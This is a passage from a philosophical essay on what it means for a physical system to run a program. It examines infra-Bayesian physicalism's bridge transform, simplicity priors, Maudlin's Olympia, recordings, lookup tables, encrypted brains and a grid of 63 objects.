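Part of this advantage disappears when we consider all the hypotheses of the same kind. It takes about 83 bits to pick out one atom from a rock with 10²⁵ atoms, but there are also 10²⁵ atoms to pick, so those 83 bits don't reduce the hypotheses' combined weight. That weight is still reduced by the bits needed to describe H and the code, and a simulated town would need an enormous number of them. If H were only 20 bits long, the combined weight could be as high as one in a million. Even then, an agent that wants H to run would have a worst expected loss of at least 0.999999 if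 it did nothing and 0 if it started its computer.

### Whether the prior solves the problem

There is a good case that this solves the mapping problem. On the simple mapping account, all of Putnam's labellings count, because all of them exist. But an agent has to divide its probability among hypotheses, so it can't believe all of them. It also has its prior before it chooses what to do, so it can't switch hypotheses to improve its score, as it could switch between interpretations of Searle's wall. And it needs this kind of prior for reasons unrelated to whether rocks compute. Kosoy gives the example of a hypothesis that any scientist would dismiss, that the constants of physics change when someone throws a towel over a camera. A hypothesis that there is a special connection between one grain and one program seems no more plausible.

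But there is also a good case that appealing to simplicity only moves the problem, because how simple a hypothesis is depends on the language we use to write it. If a language has a single word for "in the condition that matches H's output", the Putnam-style hypothesis is short. Choosing a language then settles much of what choosing a labelling scheme settled before. Scientists can often ignore this, because enough evidence outweighs the differences between reasonable languages, but no evidence distinguishes the two hypotheses about the grain.

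The prior also matters for the laptop. Suppose it displays a thousand digits of π. On the intended hypothesis, what the screen shows depends on the output of the laptop's program. Another hypothesis contains its own short program for the digits of π, uses that to compute what the screen shows, and keeps the screen the same whatever the agent supposes about the laptop's program. This second hypothesis is hardly longer than the first and fits the same observations, but under it the laptop is like the rock, and the program might not be running.

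The prior could also favour the intended hypothesis by giving less weight to hypotheses that require a lot of computing, because the intended one takes the digits from *y* instead of calculating them. This is the limit on effort that Manheim's argument suggested for mappings, applied to hypotheses. Kosoy also mentioned priors with limited computing to Filan, but the reason was to make the agent's decisions computable.

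She and Appel did not define a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses in 2021. She told Filan that one was not hard to construct, though she has elsewhere called finding the ultimate prior for general intelligence a big open problem. She has also considered removing the physical worlds from the theory and putting a simplicity prior directly on beliefs about which computations run. In that version, whether a rock runs H would depend almost entirely on the prior.

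On balance, the problem remains, but in a more manageable form. General rules about which machines run which programs must now be tested against evidence, and the strange pairings of machine and program that the evidence doesn't rule out get little weight under any language people would ordinarily use.

Whether this makes what runs independent of the agent depends on whether there are facts about what would have happened if something mathematically impossible had been true. If H outputs 0, it is mathematically impossible for it to output 1. If there is still a fact about what the grain would have been like if H had output 1, the Putnam-style hypothesis can be false, and a good prior is a guide to the truth. If there is no such fact, the hypothesis can't be called false, only longer than its rival, and the prior partly determines which computations count as running.

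### What the agent already knows

An agent that is certain of H's output has to count H as running, even if the world contains only a rock. Likewise, any mathematical claim that Θ takes for granted is manifest whatever the physical world is like. In Kosoy's example, the universe always counts as running 2+2.

Having the agent treat H's two outputs as equally likely doesn't help. Kosoy has explained that if the agent's hypothesis is a single probability distribution, the bridge transform degenerates, and more or less every program is always running.

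A small case, which she does not work through, shows why. The physical world contains only a rock in one fixed condition, and the agent thinks that H is as likely to output 0 as 1. Θ then contains the contributions that give each output a weight of at most 0.5. A contribution in Br(Θ) can divide its weight among four possibilities:

| H's output | α | Is H running? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | Yes | *p* |
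| 1 | {1} | Yes | *q* |
| 0 | {0, 1} | No | *u* |
| 1 | {0, 1} | No | *v* |

If we change every output to 0, we delete the second row, and all the remaining weight is on output 0. Since Θ allows at most 0.5 there,

*p* + *u* + *v* ≤ 0.5.

If we change every output to 1, we delete the first row, and so

*q* + *u* + *v* ≤ 0.5.

Adding these gives *p* + *q* + 2*u* + 2*v* ≤ 1. If the contribution is a full probability distribution, then *p* + *q* + *u* + *v* = 1, so *u* and *v* must both be 0. Every full distribution in Br(Θ) therefore puts all its weight on H running, although the rock has nothing to do with H.

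The same reasoning covers any number of programs and physical worlds. When we add the inequalities for all the computational universes, the weight on a set α with *k* members counts *k* times, and the total still can't exceed 1. A full distribution must therefore give all its weight to sets with one member, which means every program is running.

The collapse is not quite complete, because Br(Θ) also contains contributions with a total below 1. One of them puts a weight of 0.5 on H not running and no weight anywhere else, so the upper probability that H is not running is 0.5. This upper probability would be 0.001 with a thousand equally likely outputs, and 1 if the agent had no view about the output.

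Between these extremes, the more definite the agent's opinion about H's output, the less probability a full distribution can put on H not running. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of H outputting 0 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Each of the two inequalities then has 0.7 on the right, so a full distribution can put at most 0.4, the width of the agent's range, on H not running.

Suppose the agent that wants to prevent the nightmare program N thinks the dreamer has a 50% chance of waking up screaming. With the computer off, Br(Θ) contains the distribution with a weight of 0.5 on each of the first two rows. No weight in it can move to a larger α, so it is maximal, and the conservative transform keeps it. The agent's worst expected loss is then 1 whether the computer is on or off, so the agent has no reason to switch it off. An agent with no view about how the nightmare ends would switch it off.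 But an opinion about how the nightmare would end seems irrelevant to whether anyone is having it.

Kosoy and Appel can reply that an agent shouldn't have such an opinion about a program it hasn't run, and their theory does give the agent Knightian uncertainty instead. But people often assign rough probabilities to mathematical claims they haven't checked, and anyone who used the transform with those probabilities would conclude that far too much is running.

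### A second agent

Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which computations run, and conclude only that there may be a sense in which manifest facts are objective. They write that at first there seems to be no such fact, because whatever a hypothesis takes for granted is manifest, and a hypothesis is only what some agent believes. In their argument for objectivity, an agent G has learned Θ, which includes the mathematical fact *F*. Because G is part of the physical universe, the state of the universe now reflects the truth of *F*. A second agent, G′, that knows G to be a rational physicalist must therefore agree that if G learns Θ, then *F* is manifest.

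The argument works if G learned *F* by calculating it. Suppose G has run H in its head and G′ has not. G′ knows that G remembers a 0 if H outputs 0 and a 1 if H outputs 1. To G′, G's memory is therefore like a screen it can't see, so G′ concludes that H is running. G agrees, although only G knows the output. But they agree because of what is in G's memory, not because of anything in the rock.

It fails if G's certainty has some other source. Suppose a designer correctly guessed that H outputs 0 and wrote this into G as an axiom. G is certain of the output, so it counts H as running. But G′ knows about the guess, so it can infer that G would have been just as certain of 0 if H had output 1. If nothing else depends on H, G′ has no reason to think H is running.

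One can reply that G didn't learn the output, so it isn't the kind of agent Kosoy and Appel had in mind. That seems right, but the bridge transform doesn't detect the difference. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* requires that an agent be sure of an answer only if something has computed it. If we apply either transform to G's beliefs, the result meets this requirement because H counts as running. To find out that nothing computed the answer, we have to examine how G came to believe it.

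G and G′ can also disagree when neither has made a mistake of this sort. Suppose neither has run H. G gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the grain encodes H's output, while G′ gives it almost none. Kosoy and Appel's argument doesn't apply, because G's opinion comes from its prior, not from anything it has learned. G thinks H is probably already running in the rock, and G′ sees no reason to think so. If H outputs 0 and the grain is in *r*₀, no observation will settle the dispute. Running H on a computer would end the disagreement about whether the universe runs H, but only by making H run. The programs that an agent has to decide whether to start are the ones that nobody has run yet.

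Kosoy hoped that a theorem would limit such disagreements. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must assign an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Kosoy told Filan that this theorem need not apply to the usual kind of agent, because each one's prior describes the world from its own point of view. She conjectured that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree, since none of them privileges its own position.

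She also pointed out that the theory gives different agents a shared domain of truth: which programs are running and what they output. That helps agents understand one another, but G and G′ already do. They have the same program and the same grain in mind, and they disagree because their priors differ. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them because it assumes a common prior. Removing the agent's point of view from the prior takes away one reason for two priors to differ, but they can still differ in the language they use to measure the length of hypotheses. A theorem of the kind Kosoy conjectured could show that what runs doesn't depend on where an agent is in the universe. To show that it doesn't depend on the agent at all, one would also have to argue that some priors are correct and that G's is not among them.

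## Recordings, lookup tables, idle parts and encrypted computers

Two agents with the same prior could still disagree about what the universe runs if they used different accounts of implementation. Almost everyone wants an account that excludes rocks, so the accounts differ more over machines that are clearly related to the program, such as a computer with a disabled circuit or a film of a finished run. If two accounts disagree about such a machine, an agent that wants H to run has a different loss under each.

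### A block that touches nothing

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, starts with Klara, a clockwork Turing machine whose tape is a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Suppose that running a certain program on a certain tape is enough for having a toothache. Maudlin turns Klara into a much lazier machine, Olympia, in three steps:

1. Work out which trough Klara visits at each step of this run, and rearrange the troughs in that order. If she visits a trough twice, build a second one and join the two with a pipe.
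2. Replace Klara with an arm that travels along the row, filling and emptying the troughs as she would have done.
3. At each trough, add a copy of Klara, jammed by a wooden block in the state she would have been in at that step. A chain connects the block to a float in the trough. If the water isn't at the expected level, the float moves and pulls out the block, the copy takes over, and the arm stops.

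The arm alone doesn't respond to the water, so at most it computes a constant function. Olympia would respond correctly to any tape with the copies attached, so it then satisfies the strong conditionals for Klara's program. But on the original tape no float moves, and the copies stand still while the arm runs.

Maudlin then hangs a thin piece of metal between the motionless gear teeth of each copy, not touching them. If a float did move, its copy would now jam, so Olympia no longer runs the program. On the original tape, her physical activity is exactly the same as before. Maudlin assumes that what someone experiences at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. If so, the metal can't end the toothache, so running the program can't be what produces it.

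Maudlin's argument doesn't need Putnam's theorem. As Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, Maudlin does not assume that complex objects implement every automaton. He is attacking the requirement that philosophers use to answer Putnam. Chalmers acknowledged the difficulty in a note, saying that such conditionals are part of what computational organisation is and that the argument deserved a thorough treatment of its own. Hardcastle replies in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin misconceives the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness is still possible.

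The same reasoning applies to value. Suppose the nightmare program N includes instructions for what happens in the dream if a telephone rings in the room, and the telephone never rings. An agent that wants to prevent N could leave the computer on and disable only the circuit for those instructions. On the counterfactual account, the agent's loss would fall from 1 to 0, even though the computer's activity would be the same. It is hard to believe that this would help the dreamer.

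*Re: Implementation*, a message to an online mailing list, suggests that although the block changes which computation the machine performs, the new computation may be conscious too. The agent's loss could therefore also include the version of N that lacks the telephone. But N has other unused instructions, and someone could disable them one at a time. If every resulting program counts as a nightmare, so does the last, which can only go through one fixed sequence of states, like Maudlin's arm. If the last one doesn't count, disabling some unused instruction must have ended the nightmare.

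Idle parts may matter for other values. Maudlin allows that intelligence, unlike a toothache, seems to depend on what a system could do. He doubts that this helps much, since Olympia would then solve a problem intelligently only when the metal was out. An agent that valued a simulated town partly because its people could cope with a flood might reasonably care about a circuit that only a flood would activate. But valuing the town's resilience doesn't make anyone's happiness depend on the circuit when there is no flood.

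Several restrictions on the mapping exclude Olympia even before Maudlin adds the metal. The arm's position shows how many steps have passed, as the hands of a watch would, and the robust mapping account rules this out if the program ever returns to an earlier state. Labelling the arm's positions also takes as much work as running the program. And if the loss describes Klara's mechanism as a list of interacting parts, one position of the arm would have to stand for all of them.

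None of this helps with ordinary computers or brains. Maudlin imagines researchers who record every neuron in a brain during two periods. Between the periods, someone cuts a connection that plays no part in either, and the researchers find that the two recordings match exactly. If consciousness requires the right conditionals to be true of the brain, the person may have been conscious only during the first period.

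Maudlin's conclusion about idle parts also follows from the bridge transform, although Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) doesn't discuss his example. Suppose N outputs 0 and the screen shows 0. With the telephone circuit intact, the screen would have shown 1 if N's output had been 1. With the circuit disabled, the machine might have jammed instead and left the screen blank. A blank screen still differs from one that shows 0, so N is running in both cases.

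The arm on its own is a harder case. Whoever built it had to work out what Klara would do, and would have placed the hoses and barriers differently if the program had done something else. The physical world therefore depends on the program, and the program counts as running even if nobody attaches the copies. Maudlin thought that the computational theory of mind would be made a mockery of if such an arm could be conscious.

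### Replaying a finished run

Maudlin's arm is in effect a recording of Klara's run. A simpler recording would be a film of the contents of a computer's memory at every step while it runs H. When someone projects the film, the frames show the right states in the right order, but painting over one frame would not change the next. Chalmers says a videotape of his life might go through the same states as he did but would not be a cognitive system, because cognition requires being able to work in more than one way.

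If H takes no inputs, strong conditionals alone do not support this verdict. A projector is a kind of clock, so one with a dial satisfies the conditionals for every automaton without inputs, whatever is on the film. Requiring separate parts that affect one another does exclude the projector, because nothing in one frame affects the next.

Other restrictions on the mapping are less successful at ruling out the film. The labels for the film are simple, we can fix them in advance, and reading them takes almost no effort. If we ignore a frame's position on the reel, its picture also carries exactly as much information as the state it shows. The three conditions of the robust mapping account therefore seem to allow the film. Anderson and Piccinini think their conditions also secure the right counterfactuals. If they are right, the film must violate one of the conditions.

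Maudlin discusses a stranger recording, from Arnold Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain". Someone cuts the connections between a brain's neurons, fits each neuron with a cartridge that stimulates it when the others would have, and scatters the neurons across the universe. Every neuron still fires on time, but if one failed to fire, the others would still fire as before. Maudlin says that a computationalist can therefore deny that the neurons still run the brain's program. He thinks the case may even support the computational approach, since a pattern of firing alone is clearly not enough to explain what a brain does.

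Under the bridge transform, both the film and the cartridges count. If H had done something else, the film would show something else, and whoever set the cartridges would have set them differently. Putnam's rock would have been the same whatever H did. Bishop's argument about traces doesn't separate the rock from the film and the cartridges, because by that argument the rock also implements the trace of the run.

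The verdict on films makes little practical difference, because a film of a run normally exists only if the run has happened. Once the computer has run H, neither showing the film nor running H again on the same input changes the loss, because the theory doesn't count copies. An agent that had failed to prevent N would have no reason to stop anyone from running it a thousand more times. Anyone who thinks each run adds suffering will find this harder to accept than the verdict on the film.

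If a film matched H by coincidence and nobody had ever run H, the film would not guarantee that H runs, because it would have been the same whatever H did. Two films with identical frames could therefore differ in what they guarantee.

### A table of every reply

A film can't respond to anything, but a giant lookup table can, because it lists an output for every possible series of inputs. Suppose the telephone can either ring or stay silent in each of the 30 minutes of the nightmare. There are then 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible sequences. A table with a row for each sequence could list the minutes in which the dreamer would scream.

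A device that uses this table keeps a record of the calls so far and looks up what to do. By Chalmers's result about input memories, such a device with a dial seems to implement every automaton that behaves the same way, including N. Chalmers thought this slightly unclear, because any table in our world is finite and there is no correct next state after its last entry. But he asked whether a human with a finite lifetime avoids this problem. He also found it troubling that even an infinite table might be as conscious as we are.

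The restrictions on the mapping work better with the lookup table than they did with the film. The device's place in the table is one undivided state, so it has no parts that interact as the parts of N do. We can also recover every call so far from that place, while N may have returned to a state that carries no trace of some of them. To find out what is happening in the dream at a given place in the table, we would have to run N on the calls that lead there.

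Under the bridge transform, the verdict depends on how the table was made. If someone filled it in by running N on every sequence of calls, N has already run on a billion different inputs, and using the table adds nothing. An agent that wants to prevent nightmares should therefore stop people from compiling such tables, and needn't care whether they consult them. If someone instead found a reliable shortcut for predicting the screams, the entries would guarantee only the facts about screaming, so a loss that also depends on the rest of the dream might not change.

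### Computing under encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone with the key can read the result, but to everyone else the machine seems to turn random strings into other random strings. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson credits a former student, Andy Drucker, with a thought experiment in which we run a simulated brain this way and hide the key.

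Jessica Taylor argues in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025) that the simulated brain would probably be conscious even if no key existed anywhere. The argument assumes that an ordinary computer simulating a brain can be conscious. It also assumes that the encryption would resist even a quantum computer, which most experts believe to be possible but nobody has proved. From there it has three steps:

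1. Suppose the key is next to the computer. When we decrypt the output, we get what the unencrypted brain would have produced, which might include an essay about consciousness. The encryption is just one more layer of software, and it would be odd if it removed the experience and left the results.
2. Move the key away a centimetre at a time until it is a light year off. No single centimetre could plausibly end the experience.
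3. Destroy the distant key. If this ended the experience, what someone feels would depend on a remote event that they have no way of observing.

The result is a mind whose beliefs depend on the computer's physical state, although nobody could work them out from that state in a feasible amount of time. Taylor concludes that the mind "exceeds physics", meaning that it knows things nobody can efficiently determine from physics. Either the mind's beliefs can't be efficiently calculated even from the whole of reality, or reality has more computing power than physics, or reality contains more information than physics. Taylor prefers the last two options but is unsure what to think.

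A commenter on the essay objected that the same reasoning would apply to a rainbow. The state of the air and the light determines how a rainbow looks, yet calculating its exact appearance from every particle may be hopeless, and nobody concludes that rainbows are something beyond physics. Taylor replied that the rainbow isn't obviously hard to calculate in the relevant sense, and that the same principles should explain both cases. The objection seems right on the narrower question of what a computer runs, because a fact can be settled even when it is hard to find out. In a later comment on *Celene's thoughts on consciousness*, Taylor also denied that encrypted consciousness is paradoxical.

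J Bostock asked why encryption would hide the mind, since it only maps one set of states to another, and an observer could look for the same causal structure in the encrypted states. Taylor answered that the search would be too hard. Another commenter added that we understand an ordinary brain partly by watching what it senses and does, and by noticing when it returns to a similar state. In an encrypted computer, all of this looks like random bits without the key.

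Someone else asked whether, if minds can be encrypted, every string of bits encodes every possible mind. This question is close to Putnam's argument, and Taylor referred to the existing answers, including Jeff Buechner's proposal to allow only computationally realistic interpretations. Adele Lopez suggested judging interpretations by the length of the decoding rule. By that test, the encrypted brain is quite different from blowing sand, because one key of fixed length decodes every step of the brain's run, while the sand needs a new key at each step.

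A limit on the effort of applying the mapping would let the encrypted brain pass, because decoding is easy with the key. If the limit is instead on the effort of finding the mapping, the encrypted brain fails once the key is gone, so what the computer runs would depend on whether a key survives somewhere. Taylor argues against this dependence in the last two steps.

On the counterfactual account, the encrypted computer runs the program, because decryption maps its states to the program's states and it would make the right transitions from any properly encrypted state. The mapping exists even if no one has the key. Chalmers's rule about separate regions also allows it, provided the machine encrypts each bit separately and stores it in its own place. The rule would exclude schemes that pack many bits into one encrypted block, although it is hard to see why the packing should matter to the person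 whose brain it is. The robust mapping account probably excludes both kinds, because the encrypted version of a given bit varies with how the machine arrived at it.

The bridge transform doesn't limit how much computation it may take to extract an answer from a physical state. In the usual encryption schemes, the computer needs a public key. That key and the encrypted output together determine the answer, even though nobody could feasibly extract it. A different answer would have required a different physical state, so under the bridge transform the program is running, even if the private key has been destroyed.

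The verdict changes only if the physical description actually lacks the information, for example if a screen's wires may be crossed and the description omits them.

Someone could run N in encrypted form on a rented server. An agent that fears N would then have a loss of 1, but no feasible inspection of the server would reveal that N was running.

### Sixty-three objects in a grid

Ogren's grid of 63 objects, arranged in seven rows of nine, runs a multiplication without any machine, because it would contain 64 objects if 7×9 were 64. This assumes a hypothesis in which something physical, such as the weight of the tray holding the objects, depends on the product. A hypothesis that described only the number of rows and columns would not determine the product.

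On the counterfactual account, the grid probably doesn't compute anything. Although it gives the right answer for other inputs (adding a row makes 72 objects, which is 8×9), the rows and the total belong to the same state, and the grid never goes from an input to an output. Its parts also don't interact, and counting to 63 to get the answer takes more work than multiplying.

An agent can accept this example without much worry because nobody suffers in a multiplication. What the same rule implies about the town is harder to accept. Suppose a library describes every moment of the town's history in books whose contents depend on the town's program. Under the rule, the library guarantees that the town runs, even though nothing in the library moves. Adding more of the town's intermediate steps to the loss would only require a larger library.

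The agent also can't write a loss that prefers a working computer to the library, because the two may determine exactly the same facts about the town's programs. Under the bridge transform, the books alone would be enough for those programs to count as running. Someone must have calculated the town's history to write the books, though, so the town would normally have already run on a machine or in somebody's head.

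### The verdicts compared

In the table, a dagger marks a verdict that Maudlin, Chalmers or Ogren states or directly implies. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions. "Yes" in the last column means the program is certainly running under both the liberal and the conservative transform.

| | Strong conditionals | Strong conditionals and separate, interacting parts | Bridge transform |
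|---|---|---|---|
| Computer with an unused circuit disabled | No† | No | Yes |
| Film of a finished run | No†, unless the program takes no inputs and the projector has a dial | No | Yes, unless the match is a coincidence |
| Lookup table with a dial | Probably† | No | Yes, for whatever the entries depend on |
| Encrypted computer with no surviving key | Yes | Yes, if each bit has its own place | Yes |
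| 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid | No | No | Yes† |
| What a defender has to accept | A part that does nothing can decide whether a program runs, and a record of inputs can replace the program's inner workings | A part that does nothing can decide whether a program runs, and so can the layout of a memory | A static record can count as much as a working machine, and repeating a run changes nothing |
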